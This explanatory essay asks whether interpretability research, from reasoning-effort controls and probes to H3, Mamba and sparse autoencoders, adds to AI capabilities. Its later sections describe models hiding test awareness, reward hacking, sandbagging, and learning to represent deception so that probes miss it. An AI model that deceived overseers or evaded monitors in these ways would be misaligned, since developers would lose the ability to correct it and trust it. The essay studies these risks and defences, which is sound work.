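OpenAI hasn't shared how it implements the effort settings in its GPT models, according to Raschka. Its open-weight gpt-oss models provide a clue, because their effort level is just a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning effort: low". Raschka's educated guess is that OpenAI trained both gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 with a combination of length penalties and example responses.

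OpenAI also tried to choose the reasoning effort automatically, with an Auto mode in GPT-5. Raschka thinks it was "probably more miss than hit" and can no longer find it in the interface. A probe might help choose the effort before the model starts reasoning, since it could estimate a question's difficulty from the activations. But in Tan and colleagues' tests, a probe had no consistent advantage over the entropy of the output probabilities.

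Anthropic tells customers much more about how its settings behave. Its developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level, and it makes fewer and terser tool calls. A separate setting strictly limits the total output.

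Anthropic recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, because that level provides most of the gain in capability and the max level often adds little. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic warns that with long agent prompts at low effort, the model is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Steering vectors also caused models to skip useful checks in Vitenko's experiments, so this problem can occur with or without interpretability.

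None of this shows how Anthropic produced the levels. The same description could fit a model trained with a length penalty, one trained on steered traces or one steered while it runs. Raschka's guide doesn't cover Google's Gemini models, so it provides no evidence about them.

### Interpretability in production

Interpretability tools already run on live traffic. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast interview from early 2026, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of the interpretability company Goodfire describe a system they built for Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer. The system reads a model's activations to find personal data in user queries, so that Rakuten doesn't pass private information on to other companies. It runs on all user queries every day and has to label individual tokens in English and Japanese.

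Anthropic uses interpretability in its safety work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the company used these autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

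Lindsey also explains that Anthropic wants such monitors because a monitor that reads only text can miss a plan the model never wrote out. More of a model's reasoning may happen outside its written trace, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Reasoning length is a different kind of problem because anyone can measure it by counting tokens, without looking inside the model. At Rakuten, the usual black-box alternative to a probe would be a second language model that reads every query, which would add expense and delay. A probe adds almost none of either, and a length penalty has no running cost. This probably explains the pattern of adoption better than any lack of skill with probes.

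Vitenko's VERS vector came from a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic has trained such autoencoders for three of its own models, so it could presumably build a similar vector for Claude, but that is not evidence that it has done so.

### Attempts to turn steering and early exit into products

Goodfire has experimented with steering very large models. In the interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while it worked on a programming task. Goodfire had found labelled features inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features. Bissell amplified a feature for youth slang, and the model's language changed while it kept using its tools correctly. Bissell mentioned that Goodfire had also found a feature that makes the model more concise.

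But Deng says that steering in Goodfire's first commercial interface "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". This fits Vitenko's finding that an ordinary steering vector saved less than a one-line prompt did. Deng's statement is fairly strong evidence because Goodfire sells interpretability and had an incentive to report success. She described work on using interpretability to train and customise models as "very early partnerships" with Rakuten and others, and did not say that frontier developers already relied on it.

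Goodfire's more recent *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes another detector, a set of probes for reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The probes are efficient enough to run in real time.

Tencent has released SpecExit, the early-exit method that takes its stop signal from a draft model, to shorten reasoning. It distributes the method in AngelSlim, its toolkit for making models smaller and faster. Yang and colleagues implemented SpecExit in the widely used serving engine vLLM, and the instructions explain how to run it with a benchmark script.

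That makes SpecExit available for experiments, but not necessarily a standard option in serving software. The toolkit's report, *AngelSlim* (2026), describes SpecExit as a complementary advance and gives more prominence to ordinary draft models, which work directly in engines such as vLLM and raise throughput by 1.8 to 2 times. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) announced in May that the engine's main code already supported a new generation of draft models. Ordinary draft models produce the trace faster but don't shorten it.

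### What silence proves

If a developer doesn't mention an interpretability-derived method, it may not use one, or it may use one and keep quiet. How much the silence tells us depends on how likely a user would be to disclose it. Let $p$ be the probability, before reading anything the developer has published, that it uses such a method, and let $d$ be the chance that a user would say so. A developer that doesn't use the method is always silent, so by Bayes' rule

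$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

This example uses a made-up value of $p$ = 20%, and someone who has read the comparisons with DEER and length penalties might choose a lower one. If developers using the method would disclose it 60% of the time, silence lowers the probability to 0.08/0.88, or about 9%. If they would disclose it only 5% of the time, silence barely lowers it, to 0.19/0.99, or about 19%.

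Companies that release open-weight models are probably closer to the first case. They publish long technical reports, and even when they withhold a formula, as DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab do, they name the kind of method they used. A company that had trained its model with a steering vector would probably mention it, if only because researchers would find it interesting.

OpenAI hasn't explained even the ordinary part of its effort training, so there is little reason to expect it to reveal any unusual part. Anthropic is harder to predict. Its interpretability team publishes a lot about how the company uses interpretability tools, which suggests it would be fairly likely to disclose using them for efficiency. But those publications concern safety, and Anthropic might treat a method that makes Claude cheaper to serve as a trade secret.

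Outsiders can't tell just by inspecting open weights whether a company uses interpretability to make its reasoning models more efficient. A probe or steering vector that runs beside the model could be kept on the company's own servers, leaving no trace in the released weights. A halt-vector adapter merged into the weights would be in the released file, but the file would look like any other fine-tuned model.

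Concluding that no developer uses such a method takes much more evidence than doubting that a particular one does. If six developers have all said nothing about it, each has a 9% chance of using one, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43%. At 19% each, it is about 72%. These figures are rough because real developers copy each other and face similar costs, so their decisions aren't independent. Still, the figures show that a lack of public examples is compatible with some private use.

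### Practical obstacles

A developer that wanted to use a probe or steering vector would need access to the model's activations while it serves customers. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why this is awkward. Serving engines merge tokens from many requests into one batch and split long prompts into pieces. They also spread a large model over several processors, eight in the case of Kimi K2 Thinking. Software that reads activations therefore has to match each activation to its request and avoid collecting incomplete or duplicate copies.

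The standard inference engines didn't record activations the way Goodfire needed, so it modified one of them, SGLang. The modified engine could record activations at 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight processors. Ten such machines could collect three billion activations in about six hours, compared with close to a week for a more naive approach.

Goodfire made the job easier by recording activations only while the model processed existing text. It could then ignore CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of processor operations that engines use mainly to speed up generation. These graphs make it difficult to insert a conditional step. A stopping probe or steering vector for reasoning has to work during generation, so its developer can't avoid the problem this way. The problem is solvable, since Goodfire later built real-time steering on its modified engine, but someone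 has to maintain the modified engine as the original changes.

Draft models may offer an easier route, since many already receive the large model's hidden states. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both have multi-token prediction modules, the kind of component that SpecExit extends, so access to activations shouldn't be much of an obstacle for models like these. The developer would still have to train the module to produce stop signals and check that those signals end the reasoning at the right time.

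Developers have to repeat the checks. A probe fitted to one model's activations generally won't work on the next model, and Anthropic lists 17 models that support its effort setting. Dong et al. and Zhang et al. found that stopping rules and probes can both become unreliable when the task changes, even on a single model. A company with millions of customers can't set a separate threshold for every kind of question customers might ask.

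Effort levels also need some recalibration. Anthropic tells customers to retest them when they switch to a new model, and says that the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of reasoning as on Claude Sonnet 5. Customers do this testing on their own tasks and know which answers are good enough for them, whereas a hidden stopping rule would leave the work to the developer.

The developer may also lack suitable data. At Rakuten, Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' personal data, so it used synthetic examples and hoped the detector would carry over. Japanese text then caused a series of bugs because of how the model splits it into tokens. A stopping probe needs labels for whether an answer has settled, and most customer requests don't come with a correct answer.

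Many requests have no single answer that could stop changing as the model reasons. A coding agent, for example, may work for half an hour, run tests and edit dozens of files. Yang and colleagues point out that prompting a model for its final answer works well in mathematics but fails in programming, where the model keeps generating extra text. To build their training data, they check whether the final answer stays the same when the reasoning stops earlier, which is much harder for a long agent task than for an arithmetic problem.

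A length penalty avoids most of these difficulties. It applies to any task that already has a reward, and the trained model runs in standard software. The extra work can be small for a developer that already uses reinforcement learning. Only about 4% of the reinforcement learning prompts for Nemotron 3.5 Super were in medium-effort mode. These prompts all concerned mathematics, science or programming, but NVIDIA found that the effect carried over to other kinds of tasks. NVIDIA could also adjust how much the mode saved by changing the training settings.

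Developers can train a model to report information they might otherwise read with a probe. Chatbots often need to decide whether a question requires a web search, and companies conventionally use a separate small model for this. *DeepSeek-V4* instead adds a special token after the user's message, and the model has learned to respond with the decision. This reuses the computation the model has already done on the conversation, so it adds little delay. A developer could try the same approach for reasoning by training the model to respond to a special token with whether its answer has settled. This black-box method would reuse the model's internal computation much as a probe does, without anyone having to find where in the activations the information lies.

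## Influence through ideas instead of methods

An interpretability finding can change how engineers think, and therefore what they build, even if no probe or steering vector reaches a product. For example, a developer might get the idea of training a model to report whether its answer has settled from a paper on probes, and nothing in the model would show where the idea came from. This is a serious objection to judging interpretability by the methods that developers adopt.

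### The argument over untraceable influence

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, compares interpretability to the space race, which used much the same technology as ballistic missiles. It suggests that looking inside neural networks helps AI companies notice where their models are inefficient.

One critic replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. The critic also warned against relying on the paper that introduces a technique for evidence that the technique is any good.

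Another commenter was willing to bet against this. The commenter thought Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, had shaped how a great many people think deep learning works, and that this had probably improved their decisions about capabilities. The commenter compared Olah's work to a popular linear algebra textbook. It's hard to name one advance in machine learning that came from the book, but many good researchers learned from it.

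The critic doubted that these intuitions had helped much, said the most important ones seemed to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example. The critic did expect interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved, but wasn't sure it would help more than working on capabilities directly.

The textbook comparison supports both sides, because a good textbook influences its readers, but most of them would have learned linear algebra from another book without it. An idea makes a counterfactual contribution only if it arrives earlier than it otherwise would have, or in a better form. If an idea saves a developer 20% of a $10 million monthly computing bill, and someone else would have had it six months later, its contribution is $12 million, however long the developer uses it.

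### H3 and the induction heads

The best-documented candidate for such influence is H3, a network layer from 2022. Most language models are Transformers, whose attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. This gets more expensive as the text grows. A state space model instead keeps a summary $x$ of fixed size and updates it with each new input $u$:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i$$

These models use the same amount of compute per token however long the text is, which makes them attractive for long reasoning traces. But they predicted text less well than Transformers did.

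To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, turned to research on induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had argued that this ability accounts for most of what Transformers learn from their context. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) say in *H3*, the accompanying blog post, that this kind of work inspired their test tasks.

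In one task, the model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2, the value that followed the first "a". On strings of 40 tokens, small attention models scored 100%, while two earlier state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), scored 20% and 27%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models had trouble remembering particular tokens and comparing them across the text, and they designed a layer to do both:

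$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three projections of the input, and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element. In the example, the shift part keeps the previous token, so "a" is still available when the model reads "2". The first multiplication passes the 2 on because it follows an "a", and the diagonal part stores it. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the 2. H3 scored 99% on this task.

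H3 does not read or change the activations of a finished model, so it is not an interpretability-derived method by the definitions used so far. Yet its designers credit an interpretability finding. The objection is right that such definitions leave out this kind of case.

H3 also predicted ordinary text better than its predecessors. The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better, and a Transformer of the same size scored 20.6:

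| Perplexity on web text | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3's advantage over GSS is 3.0 points without attention but only 0.2 with two attention layers. Attention layers can do the remembering and comparing themselves, so a developer willing to keep a few of them had much less need for the new layer.

### What became of H3

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. It also quoted the acknowledgements of Hyena, a successor to H3, whose designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" research that included mechanistic studies of Transformers.

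The prediction was right about H3 but too pessimistic about the architectures that followed from it. Dao later developed a better-known one, Mamba, with Albert Gu. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) explains that earlier state space models update their summary by the same rule at every token, so they can't vary what they keep according to the input. Mamba makes the rule depend on the token. In simplified form, the model keeps a share $e^{-\Delta}$ of the old summary at each step, and it calculates $\Delta$ from the current input. At $\Delta = 0.01$ it keeps 99% of the summary, and at $\Delta = 3$ only 5%.

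Gu and Dao motivated this change with two toy tasks, one of which was induction heads. They built Mamba's basic block by combining the H3 design with another standard component. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size.

According to *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), recent models of this kind typically include a more general form of H3's shift part, a short convolution that mixes each token with its neighbours. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba needs this convolution for the recall task, and *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that Mamba-2 predicts text worse without it.

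Large reasoning models now use these layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of their weights for each token, with a few attention layers. The largest member has 550 billion parameters. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 64,000, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen-3.5, with comparable accuracy. The Mamba layers account for only part of this gain, since the models differ in other ways and NVIDIA ran its own on different serving software. They reduce the GPU time each reasoning token takes but don't shorten the trace.

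There is thus a documented path from induction heads to a reasoning model in use today. It is less clear that the path depended on interpretability:

- Researchers already tested networks on toy memory tasks. Gu and Dao's other task, selective copying, modifies one from 2016.
- Fu and colleagues also drew on linear attention, a cheaper approximation of attention, for the overall form of their layer. Gu and Dao describe the shift part as a standard local convolution.
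- Mamba's central idea is older than the work on induction heads. Gu and Dao note that a 2020 paper had already let $\Delta$ vary over time. They say that later models kept fixed rules because these were much faster to compute, and Mamba needed a new algorithm to remove that obstacle.

The engineering in H3 mattered too. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) calls H3 the first state space model to close most of the gap with attention on language. It also traces the fast software behind later models to FlashConv, which Fu and colleagues wrote to run H3 efficiently. *Mamba-3* (2026) attributes its improvements to the theory of state space models.

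The induction-head research probably helped Fu and colleagues find state space models' weakness at recall sooner. Others would likely have found it anyway, because anyone comparing these models with transformers on recall tasks would have seen the same failure. H3 is still a counterexample to the view that interpretability has had no influence on capabilities, though the research may only have brought the advance forward by some months.

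### Do base models already know how to reason?

The second case concerns reasoning directly. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what a base model, one without reasoning training, lacks. They used sparse autoencoders to sort sentences from reasoning traces into a small number of categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then trained a steering vector that made the base model produce that kind of step.

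In their hybrid system, the base model writes the text while a reasoning model reads along. A classifier on the reasoning model's activations picks the category of step that should come next, and the software steers the base model accordingly. It tries several strengths and keeps the token that the reasoning model considers most likely. On MATH500, the results were:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Gap recovered |
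|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill 32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill 14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |

In the best-known result, shown in the first row, the system steered only 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. The last row fits this inference much less well, although they suggest the steering vectors for smaller models may just be less clean.

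Even in the best case, much of the gain didn't depend on timing. One general vector, trained on random passages of reasoning, raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8% by itself. The system scored 77.8% when the category was chosen at random for each token, and choosing the right category added another 6.6 points. That difference is meaningful, but the same base model's score varied by 4 points between the first two rows.

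The hybrid saves no computing, because the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model. Any saving would have to come from applying the idea behind the hybrid to training. Venhoff and colleagues see direct implications for more efficient training, and suggest that targeted changes to activations might replace full updates of the weights. They did not measure how much computing such training would take.

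No developer is known to have credited this paper for a training recipe. Developers could also have reached its conclusion without examining a model's internals. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns from pretraining, and other work in which training on one well-chosen example greatly improved reasoning. AdaptThink had already used rewards alone to train a model to decide when to reason.

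In a related study, an internal finding led to a simple black-box trick. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and left the rest of the model unchanged. The vector achieved more than half of the accuracy gain from full training. When they examined it, they found it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

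Anyone can now use that trick without accessing the model's activations, and a product that used it would show no sign that the idea came from interpretability. However, the trick had a weaker effect on a Llama model, and it would be of little use to a developer who runs full reinforcement learning.

### Where the idea of overthinking came from

Researchers found by counting tokens, not through interpretability, that reasoning models overthink, so this discovery is no reason to credit interpretability with the length penalties that followed. Researchers at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University helped popularize the term "overthinking" at the end of 2024 with *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They split responses into successive solutions and measured how much of the text came after the first correct one, which requires only the text and the right answer.

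The trial answers in later studies need no activations either, and DeepSeek could see R1-Zero's responses grow just by measuring their length.

Interpretability has since helped to explain overthinking, starting with the probes that recognise correct answers. More recently, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for the source of words like "wait" in the 7B R1-Distill model. They trained small add-ons to imitate how reasoning training had changed the network, and split the change into separate features. About 2.5% of the features accounted for these words. Removing them from the imitation shortened its responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy.

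An engineer could take from this the useful idea that removing most of a model's hesitation can leave most of its ability intact. But Wang and colleagues had already shown much the same thing in 2025 by banning the words that express hesitation.

### How influence could be detected

Citations in technical reports are the easiest evidence to check, but they vary in strength. A paper listed as related work may have had no influence on the work that cites it. Fu and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, because they name the finding, turn it into a test and design a layer to pass it. In a comparable report on reasoning, a developer would explain that it changed its reward or training data because of a particular internal finding. Searching the full reference lists of the recipes for open-weight models would be a good start, though it would miss developers who publish no recipes.

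Statements by engineers could provide evidence about some of those developers. The most useful ones would describe a specific decision and what the team would have done otherwise. General praise for interpretability is weaker evidence, and so are acknowledgements like Hyena's, since people tend to be generous when they thank others.

Timing can also help, especially in ruling influence out. A method that appeared before a finding can't have come from it, as with the word ban, which came before the finding about hesitation features. Appearing after a finding is only weak evidence of influence, because many teams work on the same problem at once. The evidence would be stronger if a developer adopted a detail that only someone looking inside a model could have known, such as a training target based on a particular group of features, soon after researchers published it.

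## Does research on reasoning spill over more than other interpretability research?

The best-documented case of interpretability influencing AI capabilities is the H3 architecture, which came from research on induction heads, unrelated to reasoning models. Research on reasoning can reach products more directly, because a method that shortens traces saves money as soon as a developer uses it. But it also competes with unusually good black-box methods. Based on the published evidence, its spillover is more direct than that of other interpretability research, but probably no larger.

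### What "high spillover" can mean

Saying that a branch of research has high spillover may mean that its results need little work to become product gains, that developers are likely to use them, or that they add a lot to what developers could achieve by other means. A steering vector for shorter traces needs little work, but it adds almost nothing if a length penalty has already removed the same text. Developers did end up using H3's successors in large reasoning models, but only after years of redesign.

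For a method that saves money, a rough estimate of the expected spillover is

$$E = p \times \Delta \times C$$

where $p$ is the probability that a developer uses the method, $C$ is what the developer currently spends, and $\Delta$ is the share of that spending the method saves beyond the best alternative. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a month on reasoning tokens with a length penalty in place, and has a 10% chance of adopting a steering vector. If the vector saves another 2%, the expected gain is $20,000 a month. Someone who used the vector's 30% saving against unshortened traces would get $300,000, which is 15 times too much. Directness doesn't appear in the formula because it isn't a gain in itself, but it raises $p$ and brings the gain forward.

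The evidence supports these rough ratings for three kinds of interpretability research:

| | Work needed to reach a product | Use by developers | Gain over substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Little | No documented production use to shorten traces | Small or negative in the fairest comparisons |
| General features | A lot | Mostly in research | Usually none for steering and classification |
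| Safety properties, such as deception | Moderate | Monitors and audits already in use | Potentially large when the text doesn't reveal the property |

### Why reasoning might be different

Papers on shorter reasoning usually report accuracy and token counts, so a developer can calculate the cost by multiplying the tokens by a price. Papers on sparse autoencoders have more often reported how well a set of features reconstructs a model's activations, which isn't something customers pay for. Nearly every developer also wants lower costs, so a useful result on reasoning has many potential users.

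There may be more left to discover about reasoning, too. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind considers reasoning models extremely neglected. Most interpretability methods study a single pass through the network, but a model makes thousands of passes to write a reasoning trace, with a random choice of token after each one. Better tools for studying whole traces might reveal kinds of waste that nobody has thought to remove.

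However, the demand for more efficient reasoning has also produced length penalties, effort levels and early-exit rules like DEER. These leave less compute for an internal method to save. In the fairest comparisons so far, black-box stopping rules saved more than a steering vector or a probe.

These substitutes work well partly because training can reward anything a program can count. Activations should be more useful for properties that are hard or impossible to judge from the text, such as whether a model believes what it writes. If so, developers may often have the least need for the results that are easiest to turn into a product.

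Google DeepMind's team applies a similar standard to all uses of model internals in training. It calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline, and expects that a method would need significant success before a developer changed its training infrastructure to use it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) illustrates how outside measurements can match an internal finding. It tracked sparse autoencoder features while models learned to solve mathematics problems. The features that grew along with the reward mostly represented paragraph breaks, section headings and boundaries between reasoning steps. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. This suggests that short training runs mainly teach a model to lay out its answer properly.

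That could be useful to a developer, who might get the same benefit from clearer formatting instructions. But the paper also contains black-box evidence for it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13 percentage points after training on GSM8K under strict grading, which depends on the answer's format, but by only 3 points under lenient grading. A developer who graded the answers both ways would have reached much the same conclusion without an autoencoder.

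### General features against simple baselines

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would provide a reliable set of labelled features, so that a developer could look up almost any behaviour, not just reasoning, and strengthen or weaken it. Several studies in 2025 compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, and the results were disappointing.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. They used 500 concepts for each model layer they tested. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the original instruction and for fluency. With scores $c$, $i$ and $f$, the overall score is the harmonic mean

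$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept in every sentence while ignoring the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could recognise a concept in a text. The detection score here is the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it:

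| | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between two average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Counting words in the text | – | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The autoencoder did worse than every alternative in the table. Even a classifier that only counted words detected concepts much better, although the test texts came from a language model and may have contained telltale words. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best autoencoder feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score stayed about the same. They attribute part of the problem to the features' automatic labels, which often describe individual words instead of broader ideas.

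In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested what autoencoders add to existing methods. They collected 113 classification tasks and trained several ordinary probes on each. They then added probes built on autoencoder features to the set, used validation data to choose the best method for each task, and checked whether performance on new data had improved. This measure of added value is similar to the counterfactual increment.

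With plenty of data, the selection method chose an autoencoder probe in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders also didn't help on average when data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a repeated pattern in which an early gain disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. A probe limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. As a result, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool.

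Autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in their data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Finding such flaws in training data could improve a model even if the finished product contains no interpretability tool. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the flaws another way with more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods.

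Feature steering did better in a more recent paper, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). Jørgensen and Hansen labelled autoencoder features using the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which suggests that poor labels had caused much of the earlier failure. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

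*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. Research on autoencoders has continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced another variant in June 2026. For now, research on general features probably has less direct spillover than research on reasoning, and the best evidence of added value comes from ordinary probes.

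### Probes as training rewards

Goodfire has used probes to train a model to make fewer factual errors. The method has a clear potential advantage because checking facts is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe how they trained Google's Gemma-3-12B:

1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe finds the individual claims in it, and another estimates from the activations whether each claim is false.
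3. When a claim looks false, the software asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes judge the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the good ones.

The team trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts and then replaced Gemini during reinforcement learning.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors, 13 from fixing the errors it did make, and 35 from placing the corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which also made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without any reinforcement learning, the model achieved a reduction of around 31% when the same probes triggered its rechecks, which is more than half of the full system's reduction.

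Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost about 90 times as much, $344,064, with Gemini and web search. They also compared the probes with prompting Gemma to grade its own corrections in text. When each method was used to choose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about which corrections were good that its written grades didn't reflect.

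This is stronger evidence that interpretability adds value than most of the results on shorter reasoning, but a tougher comparison would be with a small language model trained on Gemini's labels, which could also grade the corrections from their text alone. That model would probably cost far less than Gemini with web search, so the 90-fold saving is an upper estimate of the saving from reading activations.

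Prasad and colleagues suggest using the same method to make a model's thinking less verbose. The method would lose its compute advantage if the reward depended only on length, because counting tokens takes almost no compute. A probe might be more useful if it judged whether a particular check was worth making, since ordinary length penalties give one reward to the whole trace. In mathematics, trial answers can provide similar information, but they are much less useful for a task like writing a market analysis, which has no short answer to compare. A probe reward therefore seems most likely to add something on tasks of that kind.

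Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more ambitious approach called intentional design, which uses interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example. In the company's illustration, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder splits the training update into parts, some related to mathematics and others to pirate speech, and the developer keeps only the mathematics parts.

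Goodfire concedes that other methods, such as training on examples without pirate speech, could solve this toy problem. It lists verbosity among the traits that current tools can already shape fairly easily, and expects the approach to let models learn more from less data. If the approach did that at scale, the spillover would affect every kind of training and could easily exceed any saving from shorter traces.

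### When reliability counts as capability

A model that makes fewer false claims is both safer and a better product, so whether research like Goodfire's has capability spillover depends partly on what counts as a capability.

One approach measures safety and general ability separately, and counts an improvement as spillover only if general ability rises. By this standard, the hallucination training produced almost no spillover. Accuracy went from 69.2% to 67.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, from 72.3% to 73.0% on GSM8K, and from 26.3% to 27.3% on GPQA. But if capability means the range of useful work a system can do, it includes reliability. A law firm that couldn't use a model because it invented court cases might be able to use it after this training.

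The benchmark test also misses efficiency gains from research on reasoning, because it measures only accuracy. If a method halved the length of every trace without changing any answer, the test would show no spillover. Any measurement of spillover should therefore include the compute used for each answer.

Other safety properties have less commercial value. Google DeepMind's team hopes to use steering vectors to stop models from recognising that they are in a test, so that evaluations show how the models behave normally. That wouldn't help a customer get work done. Probes for deception or sabotage fall in between. They don't make a model better at a task, but a company might let an agent handle more important work if a cheap probe monitored it.

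Research on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is harder to classify. If a model held back on useful work and a method that acts on its internals stopped it, the model's usable capability would rise immediately. Safety would also improve, because developers would know more accurately what the model could do.

Internal tools have a clearer advantage on safety properties than on reasoning length, because a model that hides its intentions may produce the same text as an honest one. Anthropic found unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, which a monitor that read only the text could easily have missed.

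Using interpretability tools in training could make them less reliable as monitors. If training penalizes a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model might become more honest, or it might learn to represent deception in a way the probe can't detect. In its hallucination work, Goodfire guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes didn't read the activations of the model being trained, so that model could change its score only by changing its text.

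In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath says that letting the training algorithm adjust the model directly through the probe would fail almost immediately. With the frozen copy, excessive training made the model incoherent before it learned to fool the probes. McGrath still advises against using such techniques in frontier training runs today, because they could ruin other developers' plans to use interpretability as a final safety test. His colleague Dan Balsam wouldn't recommend using them to reduce deception at the current level of understanding.

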